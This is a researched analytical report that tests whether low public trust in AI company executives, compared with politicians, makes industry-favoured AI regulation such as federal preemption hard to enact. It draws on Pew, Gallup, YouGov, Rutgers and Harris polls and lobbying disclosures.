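# Public trust in AI company executives and politicians, and what it means for lobbying on AI regulation

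## The companies, the politicians and the argument to be tested

A small number of American companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who run them have become public figures. Pollsters now ask Americans how far they trust these executives, as they have long done for Congress and the president. Both executives and politicians score poorly. Many commentators conclude from the executives' low scores that companies whose leaders the public distrusts will have trouble getting the laws they want. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, any of which could be false, about what people think, how they react to a message from someone they distrust, and how legislators respond to voters.

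### The executives and the officials

An AI executive is a chief executive or other top leader of a company that builds or sells advanced AI. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Sundar Pichai of Google; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Elon Musk of the AI developer xAI, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX; and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry depends on. Five of these six met President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended in place of Altman, who gave the keynote at the company's developer conference the same day.

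Pollsters often ask about "tech leaders" or "Big Tech" without naming anyone, so respondents may be thinking of Musk's politics or Facebook rather than AI.

The officials in the comparison are the ones who could regulate these companies. Congress writes federal law. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The president can also act without Congress, through executive orders and federal agencies. State legislatures pass their own laws, such as California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models.

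Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so poll answers about "Congress" from those years are about a Republican-controlled body.

### What the companies ask for

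The request that has drawn the most attention is for one federal standard to replace many state laws. Under preemption, as lawyers call it, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject or bars states from passing them. *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described preemption as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. Supporters argue that differing state rules stifle innovation. Opponents answer that preemption would take away states' power to protect people from AI-driven harms in housing, credit, insurance and hiring, as Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* sets out.

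AI companies disagree about state regulation. OpenAI and Google supported a 2025 provision that would in effect have barred states from regulating AI, and Anthropic opposed it, according to *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* in the Washington Examiner. Yet in October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws, including SB 53. In their place, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. AI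 safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then said the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

Companies have also favoured voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. Fifteen companies made such commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The Trump administration has also used a voluntary approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may submit their models to the government for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence.

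The White House meeting of 29 September produced a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that its terms include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the hands-off approach, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

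Companies also lobby on liability, their legal responsibility for harm that their products cause. The clearest recent example comes from Issue One, a critic of the industry. In *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), it says that Meta tried to amend the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, to give the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Thousands of families have such lawsuits pending, mostly over social media rather than AI models.

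Some of the industry asks for more regulation. Chamber of Progress, a tech policy coalition, called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Sceptics suspect self-interest here too, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small rival. Because the industry has no single position, an "industry-favoured position" can only mean an outcome that a named company or group of companies lobbies for, and another company may be lobbying for the opposite.

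### How they press their case

Direct lobbying means paying people to deal with legislators and officials. The money typically goes into advising officials and drafting legislative proposals, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies report each quarter what they spent, which bills and subjects their lobbyists raised, and which parts of government they contacted. Issue One compiled these figures from the filings for April to June 2026:

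| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These six companies together paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five of the 535 members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in lobbying spending for the first quarter. Its total for the half-year is about $3.5 million, more than it spent in all of 2025.

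The latest filings cover July to September. Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23% on the previous quarter and 61% on a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That total is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. The watchdog may have included fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. A company's own figure should already include those fees, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, so adding them would count some money twice. Both sets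 of figures show spending rising.

Federal lobbying on all issues totalled $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList. Bloomberg Government, in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, estimated AI-related lobbying that year at almost $130 million, a small share. Much of what the AI companies spend also has little to do with safety rules. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers chip export controls, military procurement, health care, energy for data centres and the effect of AI on jobs, as well as AI legislation and standards. Filings don't show how much was spent on each issue.

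Companies and their executives also spend on elections, largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The industry is split here too. NOTUS (2026) reported that Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, which wants a single national framework. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

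Public persuasion is the remaining channel. Executives make their case under their own names, as Amodei did in September 2026 with an essay urging the industry to slow down. Advertising is often less open about its origin. A nonprofit group can run "issue ads" that assess a candidate's record on AI without being legally required to disclose its donors. Sometimes the backer is named openly. In a California filing from OpenAI (2026), the full name of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Political scientists call information about who backs a message or policy a source cue, and people may use it to judge the message.

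### What trust means and how pollsters measure it

Much research on trust starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot fully monitor or control. In this model, that willingness depends on how one judges the other party's ability (competence at the task), goodwill (whether it wants to do right by the person trusting it, profit aside) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable). Two people can therefore give a pollster the same answer for different reasons. One might trust Altman "not much" because she doubts his goodwill, though she thinks him very able. Her neighbour might say the same of his senator, whom he considers honest and well-meaning but hopeless with technology.

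Ability varies with the task, so it matters whether a question about trust names one. General trust is confidence that a group will act in the public's interest, with no particular task in mind. Task-specific trust, which can be much higher or lower, is confidence that a group will do one named thing well, such as regulating AI or developing it responsibly.

Trust also differs from three attitudes that headlines tend to confuse with it: liking a person, approving of their work, and wanting them to decide. Many people enjoy listening to someone they would not rely on. Someone can use ChatGPT every day, think it excellent, and still distrust the company's chief executive. Patients who trust their surgeon completely may still prefer that a licensing board decide who is fit to operate.

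Pollsters estimate these attitudes by questioning a sample, often one or two thousand people, and weighting the answers so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The margin of sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people drawn at random, and about 6 for a subgroup of 250. A sample of adults represents everyone aged 18 or over, while a sample of registered voters leaves out people who have not registered, who tend to be younger. Polls of registered voters are therefore more useful for understanding elections but less representative of the whole public. In a forced-choice question, people must pick one option from a list instead of rating each, so somebody who picks Congress over the tech companies may have little faith in either.

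### The argument

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, gave NOTUS a short version of the commentators' inference in early 2026. AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on", he said, so its backers cannot hope to co-opt a complacent public, and he predicted that Leading the Future would fail for that reason. Carson runs the rival operation and has an interest in the prediction. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

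1. The public trusts AI executives less than it trusts politicians.
2. The public thinks AI executives have too much power.
3. The public therefore wants government, and not the companies, to set the rules for AI.
4. Distrust of a speaker lowers support for what the speaker asks for.
5. Voters act on these views, and legislators expect them to.

Conclusion: industry-favoured positions are hard to enact.

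Premises 1 and 2 describe opinion, and surveys can check them fairly directly. Premise 3 says people want government rules because they distrust executives, but they could want rules for other reasons. Premise 4 is a claim about cause and effect, so testing it calls for experiments that present the same proposal under different names. Premise 5 depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote. A legislator risks little by ignoring a view that most people hold but hardly anyone votes on.

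"Hard to enact" refers to a proposal's political feasibility, meaning how likely it is to become law and to last, given legislators, voters and organised interests. It applies to requests that need a new statute, such as preemption or immunity from lawsuits. A company content with the voluntary accord of September 2026 needs no votes in Congress.

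## Whether Americans trust AI executives less than politicians

Premise 1, that Americans trust AI executives less than politicians, is a comparison, so to test it a pollster has to ask about both groups in the same words, preferably with the same respondents. Commentators often treat the premise as settled because AI executives score badly in polls. For instance, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the heads of AI companies to put society first when making decisions. That may well be true, but politicians score badly too, so it doesn't show that voters trust AI executives less.

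Few pollsters have measured trust in AI executives directly. They have mostly asked about "tech leaders", "large technology companies" or "companies" as stand-ins for people such as Altman and Amodei. For politicians, they have asked about elected officials, Congress, the presidency, the government and "politicians", which Americans trust to different degrees. The ranking therefore depends on which two groups a pollster compares and on what the pollster asks people to trust them with.

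### Confidence to act in the public interest

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2016 how much confidence they have in various groups to act in the best interests of the public. The question doesn't specify a task, so it measures general trust. Pew counts people as confident if they answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

In November 2026, Pew's list included leaders of technology companies. Pew's announcement, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), reports that 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders, a lower share than for the other groups on the list. That is true of the military (about 75%), police officers (71%), religious leaders (56%), journalists (52%) and business leaders (38%), but not of elected officials. Only 32% of adults had confidence in them, according to *One in three Americans has confidence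 in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a local news report that drew on Pew's full results. The one-point gap is too small to put either group ahead, so the poll doesn't confirm premise 1, that Americans trust AI executives less than politicians.

Only 4% of people had a great deal of confidence in tech leaders, while 29% had a fair amount, 45% had little and 22% had none.

Pew asked a randomly chosen 1,754 of the survey's 3,525 respondents about "technology company leaders" and the rest about "business leaders". Because the split was random, the 5-point difference is a fair measure of how much less Americans trust tech leaders than business leaders in general.

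The older data cover business leaders but not tech leaders. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182*, a survey from October 2025, found 28% of Americans confident in elected officials and 36% in business leaders. Business leaders also led in all ten earlier surveys, which go back to 2016 and span presidents of both parties. Their lead was always at least 6 points, and it reached 20 in early 2018. If tech leaders always ran about 5 points behind other business leaders, they would usually have been level with elected officials or somewhat ahead. This is a guess, because the 5-point gap comes from a single survey.

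### How big a gap has to be

Pew's trust figures were 28% for elected officials in 2025 and 33% for tech leaders in 2026. Whether these two figures alone show that Americans trust tech leaders more depends partly on sampling error. The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to a single percentage. The margin for the gap between two percentages is larger, and its formula depends on whether both come from the same survey.

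For one percentage p, from a sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% level is

m = 1.96 × √( D × p(1 − p) / n )

D is the design effect, which accounts for the precision a pollster loses by weighting the answers. It equals 1 for a simple random sample and is larger for a weighted one. The printed margin normally assumes p is 50%, the value at which m is largest, so a reader can work out D from the printed margin and the sample size.

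When the two percentages come from separate surveys, their errors are independent, and the margin on the gap is

m(gap) = √( m₁² + m₂² )

Pew's 28% came from 5,111 people, with a published margin of 1.7 points, so D is about 1.54. Its 33% came from 1,754 people, with a published margin of 2.6 points, so D is about 1.23. The first formula then gives margins of 1.53 points for the 28% and 2.44 points for the 33%. The margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.9 points. The gap is 5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, and the true difference is probably between 2 and 8 points.

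The five-point gap is calculated correctly, but it compares the two groups at dates 13 months apart. By November 2026, confidence in elected officials had risen to 32%, so the gap shrinks to one point when both figures come from the same month. The midterm elections may have contributed to the rise, since Pew Research Center's interviews began about two weeks after them. Confidence in elected officials also rose in 2018, from 25% early in the year to 37% just after the midterms. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Pew also recorded 36% in April 2020, when no national election was near.

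The other common case is two answers to one question. If people must choose between Congress and the tech companies, everyone who picks one is lost to the other, and the gap swings more widely. The margin on it is

m(gap) = 1.96 × √( D × [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n )

If 45% of a simple random sample of 1,000 people chose Congress and 40% chose the companies, the margin of error on the 5-point lead would be 5.7 points, nearly twice the 3 points that the pollster would report. The lead could easily be due to chance in who was sampled.

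Most of the evidence on premise 1 fits neither case exactly, because the same people rate two groups one after the other and may trust both or neither. The exact margin of error depends on how many people trust one group and not the other, which pollsters rarely publish. But that share can't exceed p₁ + p₂, so the formula for two answers to one question still gives an upper limit. A gap above that limit is too large to attribute to sampling error, though a badly chosen question could still explain it.

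Results about "tech leaders" also can't be converted into results about AI executives. Quinnipiac University came closer in April 2025 by asking whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Quinnipiac (2025) found that 5% thought so, 37% did not, and 54% said they didn't know enough to answer. Some of that 54% will have formed a view since then, but others may still answer a question about "tech leaders" without any opinion of the people who run AI companies.

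### Congress, the presidency and the companies

Premise 1 also depends on which politicians it means. Gallup, another polling organisation, asks every year how much confidence people have in American institutions, including Congress, the presidency and, since 2020, large technology companies. Its interviewers reached 1,001 adults by telephone between 1 and 15 June 2026. These are the results in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) for the institutions that bear on the comparison:

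| Institution | A great deal or quite a lot | Some | Very little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | 27% | 17% | 55% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Big business | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Congress | 9% | 34% | 54% |

The first column shows Gallup's headline figure. By that measure, large technology companies lead Congress by 11 points and trail the presidency by 7. Both gaps exceed their margins of error, which are at most about 4 and 5.5 points respectively. So premise 1 fails for Congress, which finished last of the 17 institutions on Gallup's list, but holds for the presidency.

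However, it holds only by that measure. If "some" confidence counts as well, technology companies reach 58%, compared with 44% for the presidency and 43% for Congress. Unusually few people have middling confidence in the presidency because opinion of it follows party so closely. Among Republicans, 74% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, compared with 4% of Democrats. Fewer people strongly trust technology companies, but fewer distrust them too. It isn't obvious which measure suits the commentators' argument. An executive who wants voters to follow his lead needs their strong confidence, which more people have in the presidency. If he only wants voters not to object, the last column matters more, and the presidency does worse there.

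Confidence in the companies has fallen more than confidence in Congress. When Gallup first asked about the companies in 2020, 32% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them, and 13% had as much in Congress. Those figures have since fallen to 20% and 9%, reducing the companies' lead from 19 points to 11. The presidency drew more confidence than the companies in 2020 and 2021, drew about the same from 2022 to 2024, and has drawn more again since Trump returned to office.

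Gallup's list covers institutions, but every December Gallup also asks respondents to rate the honesty and ethical standards of people in various occupations. In December 2025, only 7% rated members of Congress high or very high, and more than half rated them low or very low, according to Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*. Business executives fell two or three points below their previous record low of 12%, so their new figure must be 9% or 10%. Negative ratings of executives outnumbered positive ones but stayed below half.

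Executives' advantage over politicians is therefore small, and Gallup measured it for business executives in general. Pew's respondents were less confident in tech leaders than in business leaders generally. If Americans also consider tech executives less honest than business executives generally, asking Gallup's question about tech executives might show no advantage.

Members of Congress are also a low standard for comparison. Gallup (2024) found in December 2024 that 8% of Americans rated them highly, compared with 12% for business executives, 14% for holders of state office and 4% for lobbyists. Preemption would take power over AI away from the states, so when OpenAI's or Google's executives ask for it, they should be compared with state legislators, whom the public rates slightly higher than executives on this evidence.

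In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026), citing Pew. This figure can't be compared directly with the 33% for tech leaders, because "always or most of the time" is a harder standard than "a fair amount of confidence". People who are fairly confident in an institution may still think it often gets things wrong.

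### Trust to handle AI

For an argument about AI regulation, trust in an institution to do a specific task may matter more than general trust in it. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew randomized the order of the two questions.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 67% of respondents had not too much confidence or none in the government, and 59% said the same of companies. The same people answered both questions, and the margin of error on this 8-point gap is at most 3.6 points. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in companies. Most of the rest had "some" confidence, 20% in the government and 25% in companies.

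So people doubted the government more than they doubted companies, the reverse of premise 1. Two years earlier, this was not true of everyone, according to the party figures in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. These figures include independents with the party they lean towards.

| Not too much or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
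|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Democrats doubted companies more than the government by 5 points, so premise 1 was true of them on this measure. By February 2026, under Trump, their doubts about the government had risen by 20 points, and they doubted it more than companies by 9 points. Republicans trusted companies more than the government in both years, though their doubts about the government fell by 9 points after their party took over. Among all adults, the figure for companies didn't change. The question about "the US government" therefore largely measures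 what people think of whoever is running it.

The two questions are also about different tasks. The government has to control other people's conduct, which takes expertise and the nerve to stand up to rich companies, while companies only have to behave well themselves. A woman who thinks that lobbyists have bought Congress would tell Pew that she has no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Her answer would then look like a preference for companies, even though their power was her reason for giving it. Pew's wording, "U.S. companies" that "develop and use" AI, also covers banks, hospitals and car makers, and people may think better of those than of OpenAI or Meta.

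YouGov, an online polling firm, avoided the first of these problems by asking about the same task for every group. Its survey *Technology and Its Effects*, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026, asked how much people trusted each of 14 groups to use technology responsibly. It found that 47% trusted technology companies a great deal or somewhat, 37% trusted the US government and 22% trusted politicians. The share with no trust at all was 21% for technology companies, 29% for the government and 38% for politicians.

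The companies' lead over the government is 10 points, about twice its maximum margin of error, and their lead over politicians is 25 points. That margin of error is less reliable than Pew's or Gallup's because the formula assumes random selection, while YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered to take surveys. But a flaw in the sample could close the 25-point gap only if it were large and affected views of companies and politicians differently. A more serious concern is that the task, "using technology responsibly," is the companies' own line of work, and many respondents may have been thinking of phones and apps rather than AI.

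Respondents to the YouGov survey also trusted "the U.S. government" 15 points more than "politicians" for the same task, so an institution apparently earns more trust than the people who run it. YouGov asked about technology companies but not their executives, which means that comparing the companies with politicians favors the companies. If executives trailed their companies by the same 15 points, they would stand at 32%, still 10 points above politicians. Nobody has measured that gap, but it would have to reach 25 points for tech executives to fall level with politicians on this question.

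The Little Tech Association, a new group that represents about 200 smaller technology companies, commissioned a later YouGov poll in July 2026. Respondents said whether they trusted large tech companies, small businesses, Congress, the Trump administration, state and local elected officials, and other institutions to manage the development and deployment of AI. This poll comes closest to testing premise 1 directly, because respondents judged companies and politicians in the same list and on the same task, managing AI.

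Fewer than one in five of the 1,275 respondents trusted Big Tech, and nearly half trusted none of the institutions, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The published account gives no separate figures for Congress, the administration or state and local officials, so it doesn't show whether respondents trusted them more or less than the companies. Since a little over half trusted at least one institution and fewer than 20% trusted Big Tech, at least three in ten trusted some other institution and not Big Tech. These people may have trusted politicians, but they may equally have trusted small businesses, the most popular institution on Gallup's list in June, with 67%.

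The poll's sponsor has an interest in the result, because it exists to put checks on the largest tech companies. Its founding members and largest funders include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp. It had much more reason to publicise a low figure for Big Tech than an equally low one for Congress. The poll also shows that people can use a product without trusting its maker. Almost three-quarters of respondents had used AI in the previous three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a positive experience.

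Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) that Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and want lawmakers to rein in AI, but trust neither party to do it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that half trusted nobody. A respondent who feels this way would give everyone on any list a low score, so her ranking would be weak evidence of what she wanted done.

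### What people distrust about each group

Two groups can get equal trust scores for different reasons. Pew Research Center separated these reasons in its 2019 report *Why Americans Don't Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power* by asking how often each of eight groups did various things, such as caring about people or admitting mistakes. Respondents had the least confidence overall in members of Congress and leaders of technology companies. Low trust in tech leaders therefore predates ChatGPT's release in 2022.

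About half of adults (49%) thought that members of Congress cared about the people they represent only a little of the time or never, and similar shares thought the same of tech leaders. In terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust, the public doubted the goodwill of both groups about equally.

Adults rated members of Congress even worse than tech leaders on admitting mistakes, which is closer to what the model calls integrity. About 80% thought members of Congress rarely or never took responsibility for their mistakes, compared with about 55% for tech leaders.

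The widest gap concerned ability. Tech leaders build products and services that improve people's lives at least some of the time, according to 83% of respondents, but only 47% said members of Congress promote laws and policies that serve the public that often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people can see for themselves that a phone is useful, while a law that serves the public usually has opponents who think it does the reverse. Even so, the result suggests that companies come out ahead when YouGov asks about using technology, and only level when Pew asks about the public interest, because people credit tech leaders with competence, which counts for more when the question is about technology.

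The public's low opinion of politicians is largely an opinion of national politicians. Local elected officials, like state officeholders in Gallup's ratings, are viewed more favorably than Congress. Two-thirds of adults thought local officials cared about the people they represent at least some of the time, compared with half for Congress, and 63% thought local officials promoted policies that serve the public. But 57% thought local officials rarely or never admitted mistakes, a result no better than that for tech leaders.

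All of this predates the AI boom, and the tech leaders people had in mind in 2019 ran social networks, search engines and phone makers. Competence may help AI executives less than it helped those leaders, because people who fear what AI will do are unlikely to be reassured by the skill of those building it.

### A verdict on the premise

The evidence does not support premise 1, that Americans in general trust AI executives less than politicians. In the one recent survey that asked about both tech company leaders and elected officials, the two tied. Americans clearly trust Congress less than large technology companies, and in 2026 they had more doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI than about companies' willingness to use it responsibly. There is more support for the premise when the comparison is with the presidency and only strong confidence counts, and perhaps when it is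 with state and local officials, though that evidence is older and the gaps are small. On the government's handling of AI, the premise was true among Democrats in 2024 but not by 2026, so a change of party in Washington could make it true of them again.

None of these polls compares trust in the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or other AI developers with trust in politicians. A poll that did might find these executives less trusted than tech leaders in general. Until someone publishes one, the safest description is that Americans have little trust in either group. The commentators' argument could still hold, because low trust in executives could make legislators less likely to grant their requests, even if legislators are no more popular. But the commentators can no longer use their simplest explanation of why people would want government to write the rules, which was that people trust government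 more.

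## How trust differs by party, age and country

Pew's near tie between tech leaders and elected officials is an average across all American adults, but members of Congress answer to the voters of one state or district, and above all to those in their own party. A company can therefore poll badly nationally and still be well regarded by the voters who matter to the legislators whose support it needs.

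### Party

Each year Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the reputations of the 100 companies most visible to Americans. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 that gap had grown to 12 points, Axios reported, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had widened too. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with because Harris first ranked the company in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Overall, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th.

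These scores are for companies, not their executives, and the gap between parties doesn't show how high either party's score is. The figures in The Washington Times don't support its claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Anthropic ranked 15th with a 1-point gap between the parties, which would be very unlikely if Democrats thought badly of it.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found an even clearer reversal in trust in AI itself. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The 5,154 people in the later survey were online volunteers, not a random sample, but a recruitment flaw would have to push the two parties in opposite directions to produce this result.

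Confidence among all adults barely moved, at 46%, so the national figure does not show the change by party. Because 46% is well below the midpoint of the two parties' figures, independents were probably less confident than either party. If Democrats, Republicans and everyone else each made up a third of the sample, confidence among everyone else would be about 38%.

One explanation for the reversal is that people judge the industry by the party it seems close to. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that the public had seen Big Tech as progressive for a decade, but that AI firms other than Anthropic have "all shifted to the right". The timing fits, since Trump returned to office between the two Rutgers surveys and embraced the industry. Pew Research Center found that Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate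 AI.

Anthropic's gap of only 1 point between Democrats and Republicans also fits. Early in 2026, the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But if closeness to a party were all that mattered, Democrats should have rated Anthropic much higher than Republicans did after that dispute. Perhaps few people had followed the story, and one company is weak evidence in any case.

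Axios also mentions jobs and age. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Younger voters, who lean Democratic, worry about entry-level jobs. These fears could explain why Democrats lost confidence in AI, but not why confidence rose 11 points among Republicans, who work in the same economy.

Some people may have changed their party rather than their opinion, which is harder to rule out. Rutgers compared people who called themselves Democrats in 2024 with people who did so in 2026, so the figures would have shifted in the same way if AI enthusiasts had moved to the Republicans. But party loyalty usually changes slowly, so this probably explains only a small part of such a large swing. Closeness to a party remains the best of the three explanations, because it is the only one that predicts that Democrats and Republicans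 who kept their party would shift in opposite directions.

Older research also suggests that ideology does not fix these views. Studies reviewed by NatCen, a British research institute, found that American conservatives tended to see AI as risky but oppose regulating it. In 2026, by contrast, Republicans had more confidence in AI than Democrats did, and most Republicans wanted strict regulation.

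The parties were much closer on regulation than on confidence. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation. Among all adults, 59% supported it and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Republicans who have come to view AI more favorably since 2024 evidently still think the government should regulate it.

The party gap still matters to particular companies. OpenAI supported the 2025 attempt to bar states from regulating AI. Any new attempt will need Democratic votes, at present to reach 60 in the Senate and from January 2027 because Democrats will control both chambers. OpenAI's reputation is weaker among Democratic voters. Anthropic, which wants a narrower form of preemption, did not have this problem in May 2026, but it has since signed Trump's September accord, which may have changed how Democrats see it.

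### Age and income

Few pollsters ask about AI executives by name, but CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab did in a survey published in August 2026. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they gave 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 a list of nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The ratings below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), which places Huang between Zuckerberg and Pichai but does not give his exact figure.

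| Executive | Company | Trust him |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | xAI, Tesla and SpaceX | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Palantir, whose two leaders came last, supplies data-analysis and AI systems to the Pentagon and to immigration authorities.

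With a sample of this size, the gap between two executives has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points, before accounting for weighting. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are therefore statistically tied, but Amodei's 7-point gap behind Altman is probably real.

Amodei's deficit is odd, because Anthropic's reputation is far better than OpenAI's in the Harris ranking. The most likely reason is that many respondents had never heard of him. For most of the nine leaders, the published shares for "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so people without an opinion aren't counted separately. When Quinnipiac gave people the option in 2025, more than half said they didn't know enough about those leading AI development. Young adults also use Anthropic's product less than OpenAI's. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), another Generation Lab survey of the same age group, 61% had used ChatGPT in the past month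 and 20% had used Claude. But almost everyone knows who Musk and Zuckerberg are, so obscurity can't explain why about 70% of respondents distrusted each of them.

The accounts of the poll in TechSpot, Wilkins, TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* and Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust* include no rating of any politician on the same question, so the poll as reported can't show whether young adults trust executives less than politicians. The nearest comparison is in the Axios survey, which Generation Lab conducted between 29 July and 4 August. In that survey, 66% disapproved of Trump's performance as president, about the same as the 65% who distrusted Nadella, the best-rated executive. Asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, 26% the Democrats and 22% the Republicans. Disapproving of a president's work isn't the same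 as distrusting him on AI, but these answers give no reason to think that young adults hold politicians in higher regard.

The CNBC poll surveyed only people aged 18 to 34, so it can't show whether the young are more hostile to AI executives than older people are. Other surveys suggest only modest age differences in attitudes to AI. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of all adults, as Lahiri reported. In the Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z thought AI would damage the job prospects and pay of people like themselves, compared with 39% of Generation X, 37% of baby boomers and 33% of millennials. The CNBC sample combines Generation Z, the most worried of these generations, with younger millennials, who belong to the least worried.

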